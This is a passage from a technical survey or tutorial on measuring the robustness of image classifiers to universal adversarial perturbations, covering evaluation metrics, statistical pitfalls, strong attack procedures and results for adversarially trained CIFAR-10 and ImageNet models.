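Robustness claims usually give an accuracy, so they are best compared with error under attack. The other figures convert to it only roughly. If clean accuracy is 90% and the attack success rate is 30%, accuracy under attack is between 63% and 73%, depending on how many misclassified images became correctly classified. With a fooling ratio of 33% instead, the range is 57% to 77%. Testers can remove this uncertainty by publishing separate counts of images that went from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong label to another.

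Shafahi and colleagues object to the fooling ratio because it can rise when a perturbation turns a wrong prediction into a right one. In the example, the 20 repaired images add two points to it. A pattern that repaired all 100 wrong images and broke none would have a fooling ratio of 10% and leave the classifier with no errors on these images. They therefore report accuracy on validation images. They call the fooling ratio uncommon, but the 2025 *BackWeak* study still defines universal perturbations by it. The fooling ratio also requires no correct labels, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled pictures from the camera that the classifier will use.

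Targeted success rate is a poor measure of general robustness because forcing a chosen output is harder than causing any error. Mummadi and colleagues attacked an undefended network that labels street scenes. They needed a perturbation of size 19.92/255 to make its output match a chosen scene on 95% of pixels, but only 8.5/255 for an untargeted attack at the same 95% threshold. A classifier can therefore have a low targeted success rate and still fail often in other ways.

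### Searching for the smallest harmful budget

Mummadi and colleagues call the smallest budget "universal robustness" and mostly set the error rate, $\delta$, at 75%. They find this budget by binary search over the range from 0 to 255, running the universal attack at the midpoint in each round. If the attack finds a pattern that causes 75% errors, they continue with the lower half, and otherwise with the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a quarter of one pixel step.

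On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training raised the smallest budget from the undefended network's 14.9/255 to 22.7/255 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1/255 when clean accuracy was allowed to fall from 93.25% to 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the smallest budget from 8.4/255 to 25.64/255, while clean accuracy fell from 77.57% to 72.74%.

The perturbation budget needed to cause 75% errors is useful for comparing models that all lose very little accuracy at 8/255, because the tester keeps raising the budget until each model fails. It does not suit most published claims, such as 90% accuracy at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, 75% errors is close to total failure, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is still right 10% of the time. Two models can reach 75% errors at the same budget and still differ widely in accuracy at 8/255.

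The search can also produce a figure that is too high. A larger budget can only help a perfect attacker, but a real attack sometimes misses a pattern that exists. If this happens at a midpoint, the search moves to the upper half of the range and never returns to the lower half. Running the attack from several starting points at every midpoint makes this less likely.

### The same name for different quantities

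Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, attack classifiers with textures from computer graphics, such as Simplex and Worley noise. They report an "evasion rate", the share of all images whose label under attack differs from the true one, which is error under attack. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, report a "universal adversarial success rate", which is the fooling ratio. They also define a "robust" success rate, the share of altered copies of the pattern (rotated, scaled, brightened and so on) whose fooling ratio stays above a threshold. In the worked example, the evasion rate would be 35% and the universal adversarial success rate 33%, while the robust rate would need a separate experiment.

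The choice of measure can change how large the difference between two attacks looks. Yan and colleagues compared universal attacks on the ImageNet network VGG-19 at a budget of 0.04, about 10/255. Worley noise had an evasion rate of 55.98%, about 1.4 times the 39.92% for a pattern made on another network with the original 2017 algorithm. But an evasion rate includes the mistakes that the network makes on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues measured 70.9% clean accuracy for VGG-16, a close relative. If VGG-19 is about as accurate, about 29 points of each rate are errors it makes without any attack. In that case, the noise lowers accuracy by about 27 points and the transferred pattern by about 11, a ratio of 2.5.

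Rankings of models have the same problem. Yan and colleagues conclude that a network designed by automated search is the least sensitive of four ImageNet models. At the largest budget, their noises have evasion rates of 35% to 42% on that network and 49% to 63% on the other three. Some of that gap may reflect better accuracy on clean images. Their plots start at a budget of zero, where the evasion rate is the clean error, so a reader can subtract it.

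### Success on certified images

With per-image certificates, as in the earlier example of 600 certified images, the total number of errors does not show whether any certificate failed. The meaningful number is the success rate on the certified images alone. With $C$ for the set of images certified at the size of the pattern, it is

$$V(\delta) = \frac{\#\{i \in C : \hat{k}(x_i+\delta) \ne \hat{k}(x_i)\}}{\#\,C}$$

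The success rate on certified images, for perturbations within the certified bound, should be exactly zero for deterministic certificates, while randomised smoothing allows occasional failures. This measure does not apply to certified universal accuracy, which does not identify which images are robust.

The formula counts changed labels instead of errors because some certificates, including those from randomised smoothing, guarantee that the prediction stays the same even if it is wrong. If the predicted label changes on a certified but misclassified image, the certificate has failed, and the ordinary success rate would miss this failure. The set $C$ depends on the pattern. Where each image has its own certified radius, fewer certificates cover a larger pattern, and counting images whose certificates don't cover it would produce false alarms.

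A success rate of zero only weakly supports the certificate. Certifiers tend to succeed on images far from any decision boundary, and an attack would probably fail on most of these even if the proof were wrong.

### Held-out images

A pattern can work better on the images it was computed from than on others. Mummadi and colleagues point out that this overfitting gets worse as fewer images share a pattern. The standard check is to compare results on the images used to compute the pattern with results on held-out ones, but the measure has to allow for differences in clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues computed a pattern for VGG-16 from 5,000 ImageNet training images. The network had already learned from the training set, so without the pattern it classified 81.4% of training images correctly, against 70.9% of validation images. With the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.1% on training images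 and 22.5% on validation images. These are relative drops of 72% and 68%, so the pattern was slightly less effective on new images, although accuracy under attack alone suggests the opposite.

Choosing the best of several patterns also fits the pattern to the images used for the choice. Suppose a tester computes 20 patterns that all leave the true accuracy at 65%, tries them on the same 1,000 images and reports the lowest accuracy. If the patterns' chance errors are unrelated, the reported accuracy will be nearly three percentage points too low on average. For a claim about new images, the tester therefore needs separate sets of images for computing the patterns, choosing the best one and measuring its success rate.

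### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images differs by chance from the rate on all images of that kind. If the tester fixes the pattern first and then draws $n$ images independently, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a measured rate $\hat{p}$ is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For the 65% accuracy in the example, this gives an interval of 62% to 68%. With 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the margin shrinks to about one percentage point. Mummadi and colleagues measured errors on 512 test images, where a rate of 75% has a margin of almost four points. The approximation is inaccurate for rates near 0% or 100%, which need an exact or Wilson interval.

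Xu and Singh use a bound that holds for any rate and any sample size. To be within $\psi$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\phi$, a sample of

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

is enough. They apply it to random alterations of a pattern, and need 738 of them for an accuracy of five points at 95% confidence. The same mathematics applies to independently drawn images. An accuracy of one point takes 18,445 images by this bound, or about 9,600 by the approximate formula in the worst case.

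The tester needs a confidence interval only if the defender's claim extends beyond the images tested. If the defender claims 67% accuracy on images in general, for example, a result of 65% on 1,000 new images does not contradict the claim, because the difference is within sampling error.

When two patterns are tested on the same images, the uncertainty in the difference between their success rates depends on how many images only one of them causes the classifier to get wrong. Suppose the classifier gets 650 of 1,000 images right under pattern A and 630 under pattern B. If 40 images are misclassified only under B and 20 only under A, the difference is about 2.6 standard errors and probably real. If the counts are 160 and 140, it is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so the tester has to keep the individual predictions to tell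 them apart.

### Random noise as a baseline

Some classifiers make mistakes under any visible disturbance. A tester can add a random pattern of the same size as the adversarial one to the same images to find out how much of the damage comes from the adversarial pattern's design. Yan and colleagues use Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black or white pixels) as baselines at every budget. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that Gabor and Perlin noise, both used in computer graphics, had significantly higher universal evasion rates than random noise.

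The random pattern should use the whole budget, with each pixel value set to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. Optimised patterns often push most pixels to these limits. Noise drawn uniformly between the limits has only about 58% of the Euclidean length of a pattern at the limits, so comparing against it overstates the benefit of optimisation. If full-budget noise lowers accuracy by 20 points and the universal perturbation lowers it by 25, the classifier is sensitive to noise, and optimising the pattern added only 5 points.

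### Results for each class

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* reports how one pattern at 8/255 affected an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on each class. Accuracy fell for every class except "bird". This would be expected if the pattern carries the features of a bird, since it would push other images towards that label and leave bird images correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, many classes kept a high accuracy.

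The paper reports an overall accuracy of 20.9% for the CIFAR-10 network under universal attack. If accuracy on birds, a tenth of the images, stayed near 95%, birds account for almost half of that figure, and accuracy on the other nine classes averages about 13%. The overall figure then depends heavily on how many birds the test set contains. Defended models also vary in accuracy by class. After universal adversarial training, accuracy under attack was clearly lower for birds, cats, deer and dogs than for the other classes.

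When the same researchers computed a separate pattern for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in every class of CIFAR-10. They note that a real attacker could not use these patterns without knowing the true class of each image in advance. A tester may still use them to test a claim about per-image attacks, because in those attacks the attacker has the image and its label.

Results per class are less precise because each uses fewer images. The ImageNet validation set has 50 per class, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a class with 50% accuracy. Recording which wrong labels the images receive is also useful. Mummadi and colleagues found that successful untargeted patterns spread the predictions over many more classes after adversarial training.

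### Curves over budgets

Accuracy at one budget can give a misleading ranking. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026) evaluated 30 defended models with per-image attacks over a range of budgets. As the budget moved away from the standard one, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the max-pixel ranking. However, they saw only one pair of models change order above the standard budget in the max-pixel norm.

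Scionis and colleagues get a curve from each attack because the attack searches for the smallest harmful perturbation of each image. The curve shows how many of the perturbations found are larger than a given budget. A universal pattern has no separate size for each image, so the tester needs a new optimisation for every budget. Scaling one finished pattern up and down takes less compute and gives a valid upper bound on accuracy at each budget, but the bound is probably loose.

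The curve is also a check on the attack. Any pattern allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the worst pattern cannot rise with the budget. If the measured accuracy does rise, the attack missed the worst pattern at the larger budget, and the tester should at least reuse the smaller pattern there. At a budget of 255/255, the tester knows in advance that accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be brought down to 10%, because a pattern that adds or subtracts 255 everywhere turns every image into the same picture once the pixel values are clipped.

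### The worst result instead of the mean

Attackers can choose their best method, so a defence should be judged by its result against the strongest attack. Suppose three patterns leave a classifier at 85% accuracy and a fourth leaves it at 15%, while a second classifier stays at 60% under all four. The first has the higher mean accuracy, 67.5%, but an attacker with the fourth pattern can make it misclassify most images. A defender could also raise the mean just by adding more weak attacks to the test.

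DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences (Ling et al., 2019), ranked defences by such averages. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argues that DEEPSEC's results greatly misrepresent both the attacks and the defences. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave the highest "average security" to the defence NAT, although earlier work with stronger attacks had found it less accurate than PGD adversarial training under every norm. Carlini discusses per-image attacks, but the same mistakes would spoil a test with universal perturbations.

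DEEPSEC also averaged over different norms, although no real attacker picks norms and attacks at random. According to Carlini, a robustness of 60% then means that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick a norm at random (max-pixel 50% of the time, Euclidean 45%, and the number of changed pixels 5%) and then pick a random attack for that norm.

DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for a one-step attack on a PGD-trained network and 16.3% for the iterative version, which earlier work had found to be much stronger. The two rates have different denominators. DEEPSEC computed the attacks on an undefended network, replayed them on the PGD-trained one, and counted only the images that had fooled the undefended network. That left 134 of 1,000 images for the one-step attack and all 1,000 for the iterative attack, so the one-step attack fooled about 52 of the images counted and the iterative attack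 163.

In another table, attacks on handwritten digits succeed less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This is impossible for an attack that works properly. Carlini adds that a budget of 0.5 is enough for a per-image attacker to turn any picture solid grey.

DEEPSEC reported no error bars. When Carlini ran its implementation of a one-step attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing 1,000 images at random would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. A confidence interval from a single run can therefore be far too narrow for comparing two attacks. Universal attacks also need repeated runs, because many of them process the images in random batches and some also start from a random pattern.

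An average over patterns is the right measure only for an attacker who must choose a pattern blindly, because that average is the evasion rate they should expect. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples* gives the full distribution of evasion rates for randomly generated patterns. On VGG-19, about 12% of the Gabor patterns had an evasion rate of around 80%. An attacker who can test patterns beforehand would therefore need about eight attempts, on average, to find one that reaches 80%.

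## Building a universal attack strong enough to count as a test

A weak search for a universal pattern can make a classifier's measured accuracy under attack far higher than its true accuracy under attack. Most recent attacks build on a simple algorithm that adjusts one shared pattern to raise the average loss over small batches of images. Shafahi and colleagues introduced this algorithm as a faster replacement for the 2017 method. The algorithm is a good default for a test, and running other attacks as well helps catch cases where it fails.

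### The standard procedure

1. Set aside separate images for computing the pattern, choosing among patterns and measuring the result. Start with a pattern $\delta$ of zeros or of random values within the budget.
2. Draw a random batch of images, add $\delta$ to each of them, and clip the results to the valid pixel range.
3. Run the complete classifier on the batch, including any cleaning step. Compute the loss for each image, replace any loss above a cap $\beta$ with $\beta$, and take the average.
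4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to $\delta$, and move every value of $\delta$ by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Project $\delta$ back into the budget by trimming any value beyond $\pm\varepsilon$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until accuracy on the images for choosing stops falling.
7. Restart from other starting patterns, and keep the pattern that leaves the lowest accuracy on the images for choosing.
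8. Add that pattern to the held-out images and record every prediction.

For a batch $B$, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$g = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\delta \min\{L(x+\delta,\,y),\ \beta\}$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

For a Euclidean budget, the tester scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks $\delta$ whenever it is longer than $\varepsilon$.

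On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues computed patterns from 5,000 training images in ten passes, with steps of 1/255 and a budget of 10/255.

### Why the loss needs a cap

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so as $p$ approaches zero, the loss of a single image can grow until it outweighs the losses of all the others.

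Suppose a batch has ten images. Pattern A lowers the probability of the correct class to one in a billion on one image, a loss of 20.7, and leaves it at 0.9 on the other nine. The average loss is 2.17. Pattern B lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.2 on all ten images and puts another class above it, so all ten predictions are wrong, but the average loss is only 1.61. An optimiser that maximises plain cross-entropy therefore selects pattern A, which causes one error, over pattern B, which causes ten. If each image's loss is capped at 1.61, pattern A averages only 0.26 and pattern B still averages 1.61.

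Different images push the perturbation in different directions, and without a cap on each image's loss, making a few errors extremely confident raises the total loss more than adding new errors does. Mummadi and colleagues call this a "winner-takes-all" tendency. With a cap, an image whose loss has reached the limit contributes no gradient, so only the remaining images affect the next update. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network Inception-V3 with and without a cap, using five random sets of images for each setting, and the capped attack was stronger.

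Mummadi and colleagues capped each image's loss at $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, while Shafahi and colleagues capped it at 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the correct class. With $K$ classes, the correct class can still be the most probable one as long as its probability is above $1/K$, so with a cap below $\log K$, the attack may stop optimizing against an image before the classifier gets it wrong. Since $\log K$ is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000, a cap of 1.61 is slightly risky on CIFAR-10 and more so on ImageNet. A cap of 9 avoids this problem but gives confident errors more weight, and trying both caps takes little compute.

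A margin loss avoids the dependence on the number of classes. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) compares the log-probability of the best wrong class with that of the correct class. The difference changes sign exactly when the prediction becomes wrong, so a cap just past zero removes each image as soon as the pattern fools it. The choice of loss seems to matter little on undefended networks. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, ran the standard attack on five ImageNet networks with capped cross-entropy and a loss on the raw class scores, and the fooling ratios differed by less than two percentage points on each network. The difference may be larger on a defended network, because cross-entropy gradients can vanish when a classifier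 is extremely confident.

Liu and colleagues use the classifier's predictions on clean images as labels, which suits the fooling ratio. For a claim about accuracy, the tester should use the true labels, so that the attack is not optimised to change predictions that are already wrong.

### How far a poor optimiser misleads

Shafahi and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%, using four rules for updating the pattern. They kept the loss, the 5,000 images, the batch size of 128 and the budget of 8/255 the same each time. Plain gradient descent reduced accuracy to 42.56%. Gradient descent with momentum reduced it to 13.08%, Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step for each value) to 13.30%, and the sign steps of projected gradient descent to 13.79%.

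If that network had carried a worthless defence, a tester using plain gradient descent would have reported more than 42% accuracy under attack. At least 29 of those points would have been due to the optimiser. The true minimum was lower still than 13%, since the strongest attack in the same paper reduced an undefended network with the same clean accuracy to 9.2%.

Plain gradient descent moves each value of the pattern in proportion to its gradient, so small gradients produce small steps. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, Adam largely cancels it out, and momentum adds up gradients that agree from one batch to the next. Shafahi and colleagues found Adam and sign steps less sensitive to the learning rate. A better learning rate might have improved plain gradient descent's result, but a tester who sees only the 42% has no reason to look for one.

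Sign steps ignore the size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can cancel a large one. If one batch gives a pixel a gradient of 0.70 and the next gives it −0.01, the sum is clearly positive, but the two sign steps are equally long and cancel out. Liu and colleagues show that this happens often with small batches, whose gradients vary a lot. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but in their experiments very large ones produced patterns that worked less well on new images and networks.

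Their remedy, stochastic gradient aggregation, combines the two. From a large batch of 250 images, the attacker draws many small batches, takes trial steps on a temporary copy of the pattern, and adds up the gradients. The attacker then takes one sign step with the real pattern, in the direction of the sum. This raised the fooling ratio from 93.45% to 98.04% on VGG-16 and from 90.75% to 93.16% on ResNet-152. The method needs more gradient computations than the standard attack, so Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the temporary copy as the new pattern, which needs just as many. The results were clearly worse, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

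Adding momentum to the standard attack achieves much of the same effect as gradient aggregation with less effort. When Liu and colleagues added momentum to both attacks, the standard attack came within 1.4 points of gradient aggregation on all five networks. The standard attack with momentum is therefore a reasonable first choice, and gradient aggregation is worth adding if the robustness claim survives that test.

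### Step sizes and the number of images

A fixed step of 1/255 is simple, but at the end of the run the pattern keeps jumping back and forth by that amount. Mummadi and colleagues shrink the step by 2.5% after each update and scale the steps so that all 200 add up to four times the budget. At 8/255, the first step is about 0.8/255 and the last is less than 0.01/255. If the steps added up to less than $2\varepsilon$, a value that started at $-\varepsilon$ could not reach $\varepsilon$, so some patterns within the budget would be out of reach from some starting points.

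The number of images affects the result even more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, computed patterns for ResNet-152 at 10/255 from 10,000 and from 500 ImageNet training images. The standard attack had a fooling ratio of 90.33% with 10,000 images and 18.87% with 500.

Part of this drop may come from fewer updates. If the paper kept its settings of 20 passes and batches of 125, the attack made 1,600 updates with 10,000 images and 80 with 500. Shafahi and colleagues allowed for this by making 100 passes over 500 images, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and ten over larger sets. They still found that the attack became much stronger once there were more images than classes. Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of adding images leveled off beyond a certain number.

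Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose an attack called DM-UAP for testers who have few images. Before each update of the pattern, the attacker adjusts a temporary copy of the network's weights in ten small steps to lower its loss on the clean batch, then adjusts the images in the same way. The pattern has to fool the adjusted network on the adjusted images, a harder task that discourages patterns that work only on a few images or for one exact set of weights. The allowed adjustments start small and grow with each pass. With 500 images, DM-UAP reached a fooling ratio of 83.92% on ResNet-152, compared with 43.01% for gradient aggregation. With 10,000 images, the two were almost equal, at 92.90% and 92.86%.

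DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16, about five times as long as the standard attack. That is practical for a single pattern, but a tester with plenty of images gains little from using DM-UAP.

### Restarts and targeted runs

Random restarts add less than one might expect on an undefended network, because the same images tend to resist every pattern. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed five patterns for VGG-16 in separate runs and recorded which of the 50,000 validation images kept their labels. One pattern failed to change the labels of 1,282 images, and another failed on 1,307. If the failures had been independent, about 34 images would have resisted both patterns, but 1,028 did. Many of the resistant images contain repetitive textures or strong edges.

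The starting point can affect how well an attack works on a defended network. In the experiment by Metzen and colleagues described earlier, the attack did far more damage when it started from a piece of a real image than from a random patch. A tester should therefore vary the kind of starting point as well as the random numbers. Useful starting points include zeros, random values at the limits of the budget, a pattern computed on an undefended copy of the network, and a piece of a real image scaled to fit the budget.

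Targeted runs are another way to vary the search. Untargeted patterns often push most images towards a single label, even though the loss does not specify one. With a pattern that Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed for VGG-16, the network classified 90.1% of the validation images as "brain coral". When they computed patterns from images of only one class, the favoured label changed with the class they chose. An untargeted run thus ends up with one of several possible labels, and targeting another might produce a stronger attack.

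In a targeted run, the tester picks a label and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Mummadi and colleagues did not cap the loss in their targeted attacks. The targeted loss cannot fall below zero, so the optimiser cannot gain without limit from a single image. On CIFAR-10, ten runs cover every label. On ImageNet, a tester can start with the wrong labels that the classifier predicts most often in untargeted runs. The tester should still compare patterns by the classifier's accuracy under each one.

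### The 2017 method and trained generators

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues processes one image at a time. If the current pattern does not change the image's label, the algorithm calls DeepFool, a per-image attack that approximates the smallest change needed to cross the decision boundary. It adds that change to the pattern and projects the pattern back into the budget. After each pass through the images, it stops if the fooling ratio has reached a preset target.

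This method is a poor test for two reasons. Each update is made for a single image and may weaken the pattern's effect on earlier ones, and Shafahi and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to converge. It also stops once the pattern is good enough, while a tester wants the most damaging one.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the 2017 method with the stochastic gradient attack, running each for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. The 2017 method reduced the accuracy of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, while the stochastic gradient attack reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of 76.5/255, the 2017 method reduced accuracy to 24.87% and the gradient attack reduced it to 5.7%.

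Generator-based attacks train a second neural network to turn random noise into universal patterns. Some trained generators can produce many different patterns with almost no computation, which helps a defender who needs varied patterns for training. A test needs only one strong pattern, and training the generator takes extra resources. Generators have also been weaker than gradient attacks when images are plentiful, though they can do better when images are scarce. With 500 images, Liu and colleagues measured a fooling ratio of 47.58% on ResNet-152 for the generator method GAP and 23.44% for the standard gradient attack.

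### Attacks without training data

Some attacks need the network's weights but no real images. The earliest, Fast Feature Fool, optimises a pattern to produce the largest possible activations in the network's convolutional layers, on the assumption that these will drown out the features of any image. Later methods maximise the activations after adding the pattern to random noise or to artificial jigsaw images.

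*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) uses the pattern itself as a source of training images. The network already responds to different regions of a half-finished pattern as if they were different objects. The attack, PSP-UAP, adds the current pattern to random noise, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges each to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these pieces and updates the pattern to increase the activations they cause, giving more weight to the pieces that the pattern has so far affected least. A run takes up to 10,000 updates.

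The table compares fooling ratios on the ImageNet validation set when the perturbation can change each pixel by at most 10/255. Each pattern was computed on the network it attacks. The gradient aggregation results are for the version with momentum.

| Attack | Real images needed | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-based method, 2017 | Yes | 78.3% | 84.0% |
| Generator (NAG) | Yes | 77.6% | 87.2% |
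| Standard gradient attack | Yes | 93.5% | 90.8% |
| Gradient aggregation | Yes | 98.4% | 94.0% |
| DM-UAP | Yes | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| PSP-UAP | No | 96.3% | 85.7% |

A tester with the weights and suitable images should therefore begin with a gradient attack on real images. PSP-UAP is more useful when the pattern has to work on another network. A PSP-UAP pattern computed on ResNet-152 changed 88.59% of labels on VGG-16, compared with 81.77% for gradient aggregation. PSP-UAP also uses activations inside the network instead of the final loss, so it may still work against a defence that makes only the loss gradient useless.

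Data-free attacks can fail badly on architectures they weren't designed for. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues report a fooling ratio of 86.57% on ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, but only 9.54% on DeiT3, a vision transformer. They attribute the difference to the method's design, which assumes a convolutional network, so the low ratio on DeiT3 is not evidence that the model is robust.

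### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attack needs only the classifier's predictions, so gradient masking does not affect it. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* describes one that evolves a population of 50 patterns. In each generation, the algorithm scores every pattern by the errors it causes on 64 images, combines the better patterns at random and changes a small fraction of their values. It switches to new images every four generations, because switching every generation made the scores too erratic.

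After 64 generations of search on GoogLeNet, the final pattern lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. The same pattern lowered ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. The search never used the other two networks, so the transformer's higher accuracy under attack may only mean that the pattern transferred less well to it.

These results do not refute a claim at 10/255. The search penalizes patterns whose Euclidean length exceeds a bound that shrinks over time, but it sets no hard limit. The final pattern changes pixel values by about 7/255 on average (root mean square), but single values may change by much more. To test a claim about the maximum change to any pixel value, the tester would have to replace the penalty with clipping at $\pm\varepsilon$.

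The search is also less efficient than a gradient attack. It needed about 205,000 predictions to reach 40.6%, while the gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues reached 19.8% on the same architecture with 50,000 gradient computations and a strict limit of 10/255. Evolutionary search is therefore best used as a second check when gradients may be useless. Counting errors gives the search little guidance because the count changes only when a prediction flips. Scoring patterns by the average capped margin would also reward progress on images that are still correctly classified, but it requires the classifier's scores as well as its labels.

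### Signs of a weak attack

An attack's success rate should not fall as the perturbation budget grows, because a pattern that fits a smaller budget also fits a larger one. Yet Lee and colleagues report that TRM-UAP, an earlier data-free attack, had a fooling ratio on MobileNet-v3 of 79.71% at 8/255 but only 73.07% at 10/255, before rising to 96.70% at 16/255. Testing only at 10/255 would therefore have understated the network's vulnerability, since the pattern already found at 8/255 was stronger. On the same network and at the same three budgets, PSP-UAP's fooling ratio rose from 79.94% to 90.39% and then to 99.03%.

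More steps should also strengthen the attack, or at least not weaken it. If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the tester stopped too early. If accuracy barely moves from its starting value, the gradient may be useless or the step size wrong. This check requires a fixed perturbation budget. In the evolutionary search, the pattern caused errors on 33 of 64 images in the first generation and on 35 of 64 in the last, while its length fell from about 110 to 40. The search mostly made the pattern smaller, so these figures do not measure how much damage a longer search at a fixed size would do.

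Another warning sign is a transferred pattern that fools the model more often than one computed on the model itself. An attacker with full access can always use the transferred pattern, so the direct attack should do at least as well. In the 500-image experiment of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the standard attack on ResNet-152 had a fooling ratio of 18.87%, but a pattern that the same attack computed on the much older AlexNet changed 28.05% of ResNet-152's labels. The same reversal occurred with DeiT3, where a PSP-UAP pattern from ConvNeXt-B changed 13.94% of the labels and the pattern computed on DeiT3 itself changed only 9.54%. Patterns from two or three undefended networks are easy to try, and the next run can start from the best of them.

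Comparing the attack's success rate on the images used to compute the pattern with its rate on held-out images helps to show why an attack is weak. If the rate is high on the first set but low on the second, the pattern has overfitted, and the remedy is more images or a method such as DM-UAP. If the rate is low on both, more images will not help, and the tester should check the loss, the step size and the gradient. When an attack works well, the gap between the two rates is small, as it was for the original 2017 patterns.

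Finally, the tester should run the same code with the same budget on an undefended model of the same architecture. The table gives some accuracies that Shafahi and colleagues reached with their gradient attack. Since stronger attacks now exist, a current test should reduce accuracy at least as far.

| Undefended model | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
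| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 10/255 | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Inception-V1 | ImageNet | 10/255 | 69.7% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76.8% | 16.4% |
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet | 10/255 | 78% | 20.1% |

The plain gradient descent run that left accuracy at 42.56% on CIFAR-10 fails this standard. An attack that passes may still fail on the defended model for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as the defence making the gradient useless. If the defence has several parts, the tester can add them to the undefended model one at a time and repeat the attack after each. If adding a part sharply raises accuracy under attack, that part either makes the model more robust or merely hinders this attack, and the tester should aim the next attack at it.

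## Testing adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, so a tester has to attack the resulting classifier to judge how robust it is. The result depends on the type of attack. In an early example, Shafahi and colleagues trained the same wide residual network architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each version at 8/255.

### Universal and per-image results on CIFAR-10

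The table gives the accuracy of four versions. One-step adversarial training perturbs each training image with a single large gradient step, and multi-step training uses seven smaller PGD steps.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | One-step per-image attack | 20-step per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| One-step adversarial | 91.42% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
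| Multi-step adversarial | 87.25% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

The universal attack lowers the multi-step model's accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 86.1%. The 20-step per-image attack lowers it to 45.8%, in line with the 47% from *Obfuscated Gradients*. For about 40% of the test images, then, some perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, but the universal perturbation does not. The 86.1% may be accurate for universal perturbations, but it overstates general robustness by about 40 percentage points.

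The one-step model is more accurate under the one-step attack than on clean images. A competent attacker would never raise accuracy, because they could always leave the images unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues note that one-step training can make the loss gradient very small near unmodified images, a form of gradient masking. The universal attack reduces accuracy to 51.0%, so the one-step attack must have missed harmful perturbations on at least 44% of the images. The 20-step attack shows that the model has no per-image robustness.

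Universal adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under universal attack, but most of its lead over multi-step training comes from higher clean accuracy. It is 5.7 points ahead under universal attack and 6.25 points ahead without an attack. The multi-step model loses slightly less accuracy under the attack (1.15 points against 1.7).

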